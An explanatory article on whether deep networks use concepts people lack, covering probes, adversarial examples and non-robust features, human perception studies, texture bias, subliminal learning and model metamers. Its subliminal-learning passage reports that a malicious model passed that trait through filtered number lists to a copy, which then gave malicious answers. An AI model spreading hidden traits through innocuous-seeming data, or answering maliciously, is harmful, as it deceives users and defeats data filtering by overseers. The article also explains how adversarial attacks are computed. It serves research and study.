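# Non-human concepts in deep networks and how to tell them from human-like categories

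## What makes a network's concept non-human?

A non-human concept is a way of grouping inputs that a trained neural network uses but no person yet does. Deep networks are the many-layered programs behind image recognition, chatbots and the strongest game-playing systems. Their designers choose the training data and the learning procedure, but not the intermediate categories the trained network uses to sort its inputs. Some of these categories look familiar. Early layers of image networks detect edges, for example, and some units in language networks track quotation marks or brackets. Other categories have no obvious human counterpart. These may be real concepts that people lack, familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form, or by-products of the method used to find them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of networks' internal categories back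 to the 1980s and earlier, and note that most of it has concentrated on concepts people readily understand.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each later layer works on the output of earlier layers. The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the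 error, without any reference to concepts.

For any one input, a layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a unit, or a direction in that space, that responds to some property of the input. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-dimensional toy example in which the vector [2.0, −0.3] stands for dogs and [0.6, 1.8] for jumping. The layer's vector for the sentence "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Multiplying this vector by the dogs vector entry by entry and adding the products measures how strongly "dogs" is present. The result is 4.75, of which 4.09 comes from the dogs vector and 0.66 is a small error from the jumping vector, because the two directions are not quite at right angles.

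A layer with *d* units can have at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more than *d* features by letting them overlap, which causes many small false readings. Overlap would also help explain polysemantic units, which appear to respond to several unrelated things. Treating features as straight directions is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list several exceptions to it.

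To test whether a layer carries information about a property, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the layer's activations. If the probe can tell singular from plural sentences it has not seen before, the layer carries information about grammatical number. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only test for categories that someone already has. In an intervention, researchers remove, add or change part of the activations while the network is running and observe the output. For example, adding or subtracting one particular direction can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request.

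A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activation vector *h* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, *h* ≈ *Dz*. The columns of *D* are the directions and *z* holds their weights. The dictionary is larger than the layer, often several times over. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Each input therefore ends up with only a few active entries. A researcher collects the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and tries to name what they have in common. The entries are candidates only, since many of them may play no part in the network's own calculation.

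### What counts as a concept

There is no agreed account of what concepts are. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) starts from five conditions set by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, including that concepts apply to things in the world, act as causes and effects in the mind, and are public, so that two people can have literally the same one. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets this dispute aside and describes two roles that concepts play. First, a concept applies to some things and not to others. For example, the Munich and London underground systems both fall under *metro*, but a bus does not. Second, a concept helps perform a task. A child who has learned addition can answer sums she has never met, though if she has learned it only in part, she may go wrong when one of the numbers is negative.

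Neither role requires a word for the concept or a mind to hold it, so a network can have concepts. Researchers who study networks define concepts similarly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas new to people. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and free of irrelevant detail. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds.

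Even when a network has learned a concept, it may be unclear which part of the network represents it. Freiesleben sets two tests for saying that a part represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's function. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it, the network fails at sums it could do before.

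The second test is needed because a system can carry information that it doesn't use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates three senses in which scientists say that an internal state represents something: it carries information, it carries useful information in a form that later stages could read, or later stages use that information. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, though in a form that needs much further processing. A successful probe shows at most that information is present in readable form. To show that it is used, researchers generally have to intervene on the system. For example, when monkeys judge which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction. Neuroscientists say that one area of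 visual cortex represents it largely because tampering with that area changes the monkeys' judgements.

In networks, the two tests often give different results. Freiesleben and König (2023) observe in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that removing a neuron that supposedly stands for wings may barely affect how a bird classifier handles birds with different wings. In one set of experiments that Freiesleben reviews, removing units from image networks lowered performance on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He concludes that single units probably do not represent human concepts. The network may still have those concepts, because a pattern spread over many units could pass both tests even if no single unit does.

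Damaging a part of a network is also an imprecise test, since the network may do worse for reasons unrelated to the concept in question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the requirement that the part must be able to misrepresent. To test this, a researcher copies the part's activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. If the part represents the property, the network should tend to treat the second input as though it had the property. A specific, predictable mistake like this is better evidence that the part represents the property than a general decline in performance.

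### When a concept is human

Freiesleben defines a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. It did not include *smartphone* a century ago. People 100,000 years ago probably had rich systems of ideas about hunting that nobody now understands, so those ideas no longer count as human concepts.

Whether a network's concept is non-human depends on what people know at the time. A concept stops being non-human as soon as somebody learns it, even if nothing inside the network changes, so a finding that a concept is non-human can go out of date.

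Applying this requires a way to tell when a person has learned the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a prediction test. It defines a machine concept as any property whose value for each input depends on some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". A person studies examples and then predicts the value for new inputs, and the researcher compares these predictions with the machine's values. This measures whether the person can apply the concept. Testing whether the person can also do something with it requires a task, such as finding better chess moves.

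Freiesleben's communication requirement for human concepts leaves some concepts neither human nor non-human. A chess player might absorb a pattern from years of games against an engine and act on it without being able to explain it. The concept does not meet the requirement, but it is not non-human either, because the player uses it. Experts' inability to explain a concept is therefore poor evidence that they lack it.

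People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another about the world. Freiesleben and König point out that networks have not been trained under that pressure, which is a general reason to expect some mismatch between network and human concepts. The argument is strongest for image classifiers and for programs that learn a game by playing themselves. It is weaker for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to be understood.

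### Sweaters, shoes and four kinds of cue

Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, which defines the class. People do the same, so a network that has learned to use shape this way has learned a human concept. It could also use laces or pleats. These don't define either class (many shoes have no laces), but they are good evidence, and people use them as evidence too.

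A third possibility is that the network uses a fine texture typical of sweaters, which predicts the label well but which people do not rely on. Finally, the network could use an accidental pattern in its training photographs. If the photographer happened to put every shoe on a white table, a white background would predict "shoe" only in that collection. A spurious cue like this is often an ordinary human concept used for the wrong purpose. For example, one well-known classifier used snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves.

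The texture is the only clear candidate for a non-human concept among these cues, and it still has to pass two checks. It must still predict "sweater" in photographs from other sources, because within a single collection it cannot be told apart from a spurious cue. It must also be unknown to people, not just unused by them in this task, since a knitter may know the stitch by name. Freiesleben suggests that people do not use such textures because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance, but this does not show whether people could learn them. He takes adversarial examples, slight changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer, as a sign that networks do rely on such cues. He also speculates that useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber those they do, though nobody has a way to count either.

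### Two diagrams

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human knowledge (*H*) and machine knowledge (*M*) as two overlapping circles. The picture dates back to a 2022 conference lecture, covered in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). *M* ∩ *H* is what both know, *H* − *M* is what only people know, and *M* − *H* is what only machines know. Kim's standard example of machine-only knowledge is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and which surprised the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had yet to understand. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim compares the difficulty of understanding such concepts to that of explaining the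 Korean word *jeong*, roughly an affection that grows over time, to somebody who would first have to learn a good deal about Korean culture.

One drawback of the diagram is that it draws a sharp line between shared and unshared concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect that concepts which seem to lie in the overlap would turn out, on careful inspection, to differ between people and machines. For example, a network's concept of sentiment resembles the human one without matching it exactly. If the overlap admits only exact matches, it may be nearly empty, and the diagram doesn't specify how close a match must be. The contents of the circles are also loosely defined. Schut and colleagues use "knowledge" and "representational space" interchangeably, and they count a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so an item in *M* − *H* need not be a new concept.

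In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) define *M* as the set of every distinction that a particular model represents and uses. *H* is the subset of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, and the remainder, *X* = *M* \ *H*, contains what they call xeno-representations. These sets leave out human concepts that the model lacks, so they cannot show what a model has failed to learn.

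*H* has also changed its meaning, from what people know to what they can interpret, so novelty alone does not put a concept in *X*. People can understand a mermaid the first time they hear of one because they already know the parts. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts they extracted from AlphaZero often combine known chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. Kim's diagram puts such concepts in the machine-only region until a player learns them. In the nested diagram they probably belong to *H* from the start, since a player can spell them out in existing terms. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a concept and still disagree about whether it is "alien". How much belongs to *X* also depends heavily on what "adequately" means, and Pierucci and colleagues provide no measure of it. More usefully, they separate identifying a representation from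 interpreting it. Researchers can locate a representation, record when it is active and establish what changing it does without being able to state what it stands for.

### Three grades of distance

Some non-human concepts are new to people but learnable. Schut and colleagues place AlphaZero's chess concepts in this group. They worked with four of the world's top grandmasters, on the theory that people learn best what lies just past their present ability. A club player may be unable to learn an idea that a grandmaster can, but the idea becomes a human concept once one person has learned it and can explain it.

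Others might be describable only at length. Hewitt and colleagues allow that any machine concept may have a long, cumbersome description in ordinary language, and they compare using one to explaining what a house is every time one wants to mention a house. Pierucci and colleagues give the invented example of a representation that tracks a joint relation between clause depth, position in the text, punctuation and length. Each of these is familiar, but the rule connecting them might run to many pages. A person could apply such a rule by looking up each case. They might pass the prediction test this way and still be unable to use the rule when they have to act quickly, so it is debatable whether they would have the concept or only a procedure that imitates it.

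A concept would be beyond human grasp if nobody could learn to apply it from any amount of teaching or any description short enough to read. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may contain such concepts, but their examples are hypothetical. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could in principle understand the non-human concepts that networks use. A single success in teaching a concept shows that it is learnable, but a failure is compatible with all three grades, because the lesson may have been bad, the pupil badly chosen, or the right description not yet found.

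## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

In a well-known adversarial example, a network correctly recognised a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of coloured noise, the network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference between the two versions. The pattern might exploit a fault that arose by accident in the network's training. Or it might imitate a feature of real gibbon photographs that helps the network recognise gibbons but that people do not see, in which case that feature is a candidate for a non-human concept.

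An attacker making an adversarial example usually starts with full access to the network. Making one pixel slightly redder slightly changes the network's output probabilities. The attacker calculates this effect for every pixel, adjusts them all slightly to make the wrong label more likely, and repeats. A limit, ε, keeps the total change small. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

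Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that attacks designed to fool one network often fooled others and even produced the same wrong label. Researchers had first expected each attack to work only against its original target. This transfer is hard to reconcile with overfitting, in which a network learns chance details of its training images, though many researchers blamed it for the errors. Networks trained on different images should have learned different chance details.

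### A thousand faint clues

A toy example shows how an accurate rule can be easy to fool. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and a label *y* that is either +1 or −1. Each pixel equals 0.1*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from the sign of a single pixel works only 54% of the time. Averaging all the pixels keeps the expected value at 0.1*y* but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The signal is then about 3.2 times as large as the noise, and the sign of the average gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

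Shifting every pixel by 0.2 against the label moves the average from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*, and the same rule is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Each shift is only a fifth of the pixel's normal noise, so a person would see static both before and after. The attack works because all the shifts are in the same direction. Random shifts of the same size would have almost no effect, because they would cancel out in the average. The rule fails under this attack even though no other rule would do better on unaltered images.

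Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real image classifiers are in a similar position. In their definitions, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

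It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. In the toy case, the scaled average has a usefulness of about 0.95. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2, this falls to about −0.95, so the feature is non-robust. With a limit of 0.05, it falls only to about 0.48, and the feature is robust. Robustness therefore depends on a limit that researchers choose, usually to approximate what people would overlook. The definitions do not mention human perception, so a non-robust feature could in principle be visible to people.

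Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it does not favor a visible feature such as a tail over faint, scattered pixel values that are equally predictive.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that appear to have the wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and ships. They first trained an ordinary network, then gave each training picture a new target label and used PGD to alter the picture until the network assigned it that label. The largest permitted alteration, spread evenly over a picture, would change each colour value by less than 1% of its range. Finally, they trained a fresh network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on normal photographs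 with the correct labels.

One version, the random-label set, used new labels drawn at random. Another, the shifted-label set, gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The shifted-label set is the more demanding test because its visible features are misleading. A network that learned from them would call dogs frogs and score close to zero on the normal test.

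The network trained on the random-label set classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, and the one trained on the shifted-label set classified 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs sorted into nine animal groups, the results were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for shifted ones, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The networks also did well on a newer set of CIFAR-like photographs (55% for random labels and 44% for shifted ones), so the result does not depend on quirks of the standard test.

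The faint alterations were the main link between the pictures and their labels. A network could learn from them to recognise real frogs only if something similar occurs in real photographs of frogs. The network trained on the shifted-label set could also have learned from the visible dog instead of this pattern. When the researchers shifted the labels of the test photographs in the same way, the network's predictions matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels, so it had relied much more on the faint pattern than on what people see.

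A second experiment tried to build one training set with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. For the robust set, the researchers used a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which each round of learning uses the most damaging allowed alteration of each picture. They took a training picture *x* and an unrelated starting picture, then adjusted the starting picture's pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as *x* in the network's second-to-last layer. They gave the result the label of *x*. They had chosen the starting picture without regard to that label, so anything left over from it should not help predict the label. For the non-robust set, they did the same with an ordinary network. Those pictures still looked mostly like the unrelated starting pictures, so their labels again seemed wrong.

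The table gives the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, on normal test photographs and on photographs under attack.

| Training | Normal photographs | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original set, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
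| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that both the data and the training method contribute to networks' vulnerability to attack. Training on the non-robust set produced a network that was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

The same account explains why attacks made for one network also fool others. If independently trained networks all learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change to those features will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set made with one particular network. Attacks on that original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set.

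### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies. One concern was that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. For example, an attack that pushes a network towards labelling a dog as "frog" might make the dog slightly greener. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered pictures using only ten provably robust features. With the random-label set, the classifier reached 23.5% on normal photographs, well above chance, so part of that set's result comes from features that people might recognise. With the shifted-label set, it reached only 6.8%, below chance, so that set's result of 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features, although it is the lower figure.

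Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a new network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard PGD alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on normal photographs and 75.9% on photographs with shifted labels, because it had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person trained on the same images and labels would have.

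Nakkiran also built a task with no faint clues. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a standard network became vulnerable through overfitting. After it was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test picture.

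Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They had meant only that many adversarial examples, not all, exploit useful features, so that removing faults from networks would not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations neither transferred to other networks nor let a new network learn anything, which fits their view that transfer and learnability go together. An alteration is therefore evidence of a non-human concept when it works on other networks and a new network can learn the task from it, but not merely because it fools one network.

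Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition is empty, which is harder to dismiss. Any robust feature can be given a non-robust partner that has the same values on all real data and differs only on altered inputs, so by the definition every data set has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such constructions, which combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, but reply that the shifted-label experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the network relied on such a combination, an attack would flip only the useless part, and the network would attach the useful part to the wrong label and then fail on normal photographs. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the definition does.

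*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also offers a rival explanation to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. It attributes networks' vulnerability to superposition, in which features overlap and cause small false readings in one another. An attacker could add up many of these false readings until the network detects something that is not there. Such an attack need not involve any unfamiliar pattern in the data, since all the features could be ones that people know.

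### Signal, noise or artefact

If non-robust features are real regularities, we might expect them to be useful to networks that learn in other ways too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four training methods. One was supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. The other three don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to restore a picture from noise.

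Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust datasets from supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on each using supervised learning and three other methods. They trained a probe on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. The non-robust set worked well for supervised learning but badly for the other methods. Adversarial attacks likewise transferred well between different supervised network designs but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

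Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. This seems right about how narrow the features are, but it doesn't make them unreal. A pattern can help predict labels in new photographs even if it doesn't help fill in missing patches, and people also have concepts that serve a single task. The finding does count against the stronger idea that these patterns are part of the basic structure of images and that any sufficiently good learner would discover them.

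Li and colleagues also attacked the networks trained on the robust set with AutoAttack, a stronger method than the one in the original study. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 4/255, the least resistant of the four networks kept an accuracy of only 0.23%. The claim that data alone can make a network robust is therefore much less well supported than the claim that non-robust features can teach it to classify.

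Buckner had already argued that the choice between signal and noise is too simple. A pattern can also be an artefact, which he defines as something useful that the processing itself introduces. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. For a time, the jagged shape in his vision predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, though it was not a feature of the forest.

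A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to humans. These contrasts help explain why a mating display works. Buckner also notes that what counts as an artefact depends partly on purpose, since a film director may want lens flares.

He proposes three ways to separate artefacts from real regularities. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which patterns, as they did when they found that one step in image-generating networks caused checkerboard marks. They could try many methods on the same data and give more weight to patterns that keep appearing. Or they could intervene on the pattern in the world and see whether anything else changes. Treating the migraine would not alter the forest, but if altering a pattern that a network found in a protein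 let chemists control how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

Non-robust image features have mixed results on the second of these tests. They recur across network designs and independent training runs but mostly not across training methods. Researchers have barely begun to apply the third test to photographs. Changing the pattern changes the network's answer, so we know the network uses it, but we don't learn anything about the objects in the photographs, such as frogs.

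Non-robust features meet a modest definition of a concept, since networks apply them to new cases and use them to sort images. But we lack a clear account of any single one. The accuracy figures measure the combined effect of an unknown number of features, and the toy average suggests that some of these may be sums of many weak clues with no simpler description.

### Can people see them after all?

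For a long time, few researchers tested whether the patterns networks rely on are invisible to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's label. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 meaningless patterns that a network had classified as objects such as bagels and pinwheels. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another picture. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and agreement was above chance for 45 of the 48 pictures.

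Some of this agreement could come from matching colours, since an orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked another group to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They agreed with the network more often than chance for 71% of the pictures. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with about 10% by chance. People even did better than chance with eight pictures that resemble television static.

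The size of this agreement is disputed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that it was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from picture to picture. In five further experiments, agreement depended on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters offered, and it fell nearly to chance once they controlled for such choices. People seemed to be making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. Most pictures in both studies contained plainly visible patterns, so the results do not settle what happens when normal photographs are subtly altered.

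Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether subtle alterations that mislead networks also influence people. They first showed 38 people altered photographs very briefly and asked them to choose between, for example, "cat" and "dog". People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the alteration pushed networks towards the wrong answer than when the experimenters had turned the same alteration upside down, which largely removes its effect on networks. However, the alterations were quite large, at up to 32 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and might have hidden useful parts of the picture.

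Three later experiments, each with almost 400 people, had no time limit and used alterations of between 2 and 16 levels. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph often showed something else, so people could not answer from its obvious content. They favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like. The effect was small, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, but it appeared for every class and grew with the size of the alteration.

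Human vision therefore picks up part of what influences the networks, but the effect on people is much weaker. Alterations of this kind can reverse a network's answer nearly every time, while they move people's choices from 50% to about 55% when nothing else guides them. Such a weak influence does not amount to having the concept, which would require applying the pattern to new pictures and explaining it to others. The experiments tested neither. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that networks which rely more on shape produce alterations that affect people more. People may be responding mostly to the part of the pattern that already resembles a human cue.

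### Texture and shape

Networks and people can also give different weight to cues that both can see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, chose the shape about 22% of the time. The same type of network chose it about 81% of the time after training on pictures whose original textures had been replaced with those of paintings.

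This contrast became a common explanation of how image networks differ from people, but it describes the networks of the 2010s better than later ones. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that a much larger network chose the shape 87% of the time. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the original test, because forcing a choice between two conflicting cues does not measure how much a network depends on either. They removed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Older networks depended mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), and more recent designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Networks for medical images depended most on colour, while those for satellite images depended more on texture.

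The original finding would not have shown that networks have non-human concepts even if it had held up in full, because people can also recognise textures such as elephant skin. A network that favours texture is using human concepts but ranking them unusually. The shifted-label experiment, by contrast, involved a pattern that people had not noticed.

### Subliminal learning

Another *Distill* comment suggested that the mislabelled pictures might have taught the new network about the old network rather than about frogs. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and kept its wrong answers as their labels without altering the pictures. A new network trained only on these mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test. He then used a network that could read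 handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace sees this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues agree but argue that the new network learns useful features from the old one. If the old network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass a frog, and the new network will learn the same association. They add that Nakkiran's altered images also had labels consistent with the old network's outputs, yet the new network learned nothing from them that was useful for normal photographs.

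Language models can also learn from patterns that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then used the lists to train a copy of the original model that had no such instruction. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Number lists from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect. Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the lists came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the copy gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

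The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. It generally disappeared when the model that wrote the lists and the model that learned from them came from different families. An exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that began training from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two networks share their starting weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any inputs cannot move it away from the other's behaviour, provided the training step is small enough. They confirmed the dependence in a small digit-reading network. A copy with the same starting weights learned to recognise more than half of the test digits by imitating outputs with no assigned meaning on images of pure noise, but a network with different starting weights did not.

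The number lists therefore do not seem to contain a non-human concept of owls. The preference that the copy acquires involves an ordinary human concept, and the lists transmit it only to a model with nearly the same weights as the one that produced them. Non-robust image features, by contrast, help separately trained networks of different designs classify new photographs. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait. The lists act more like small adjustments to one particular network than like a category that a network could apply to new cases.

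## Do networks treat as the same what people see as different?

Having a concept partly means ignoring differences that do not matter to it. Someone applying the concept *dog*, for example, ignores breed, pose and lighting. Adversarial examples are pairs of images that look alike to people but that a network treats differently. Researchers can also test the reverse, by searching for inputs that a network treats as alike but that people see as having nothing in common. If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, everything it grouped with a photograph of a dog would also look like a dog to people.

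This line of work began with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that networks trained on photographs or handwritten digits would label with confidence. Some searches followed the network's gradients, while others used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. They found "fooling images" that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including static labelled as a lion.

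Zhou and Firestone found that people can guess some of these labels, but they can't when the alternatives share the image's obvious features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports an experiment in which people chose from four labels for each image. One image had a bright orange curve, and the network had labelled it a volcano. The alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from 1,000 classes with more than 99% confidence.

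### Making a model metamer

A fooling image shares only a final label with real pictures of lions, and the network may have reached that label in a different way. A metamer has to match much more closely. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. For example, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the eye's colour receptors. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks.

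They first ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activations *A* at a chosen layer. They then ran an image of random noise through the same network and recorded its activations *A*′ at that layer. The mismatch between the two is

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

Next, they adjusted the pixels to reduce the mismatch, much as an attacker adjusts pixels to change the label a network assigns. They took 24,000 small steps and kept the network's weights fixed. For sounds, they adjusted a noise waveform in the same way.

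The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations were closer to the original's than chance would explain, based on a million random pairs of training examples, and the network gave it the same label as the original. In these networks, each layer uses only the output of earlier layers, so two inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer. The set of metamers can therefore grow but not shrink with depth.

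The researchers asked only whether people would put the metamer in the same category as the original. They did not require people to find the two indistinguishable, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore which way a dog is facing, though people would notice.

### What people recognise

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard image networks, five of them trained on especially large collections. They made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then clicked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly. A parallel experiment used two speech networks. Participants heard two-second clips and chose the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list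 of 793.

Metamers from early layers mostly resembled the originals, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and in all ten image networks their performance was close to chance by the last layers. The networks still classified the late metamers as well as they did the original photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like static, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. The speech networks gave similar results, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

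Four networks trained without labels showed the same mismatch, so labels in the training data do not explain it. A preference for texture does not explain it either, since networks trained to rely more on shape produced metamers that were just as hard to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every image network tested, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. Of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training brought the largest improvement but did not close the gap, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the method to networks that process graphs.

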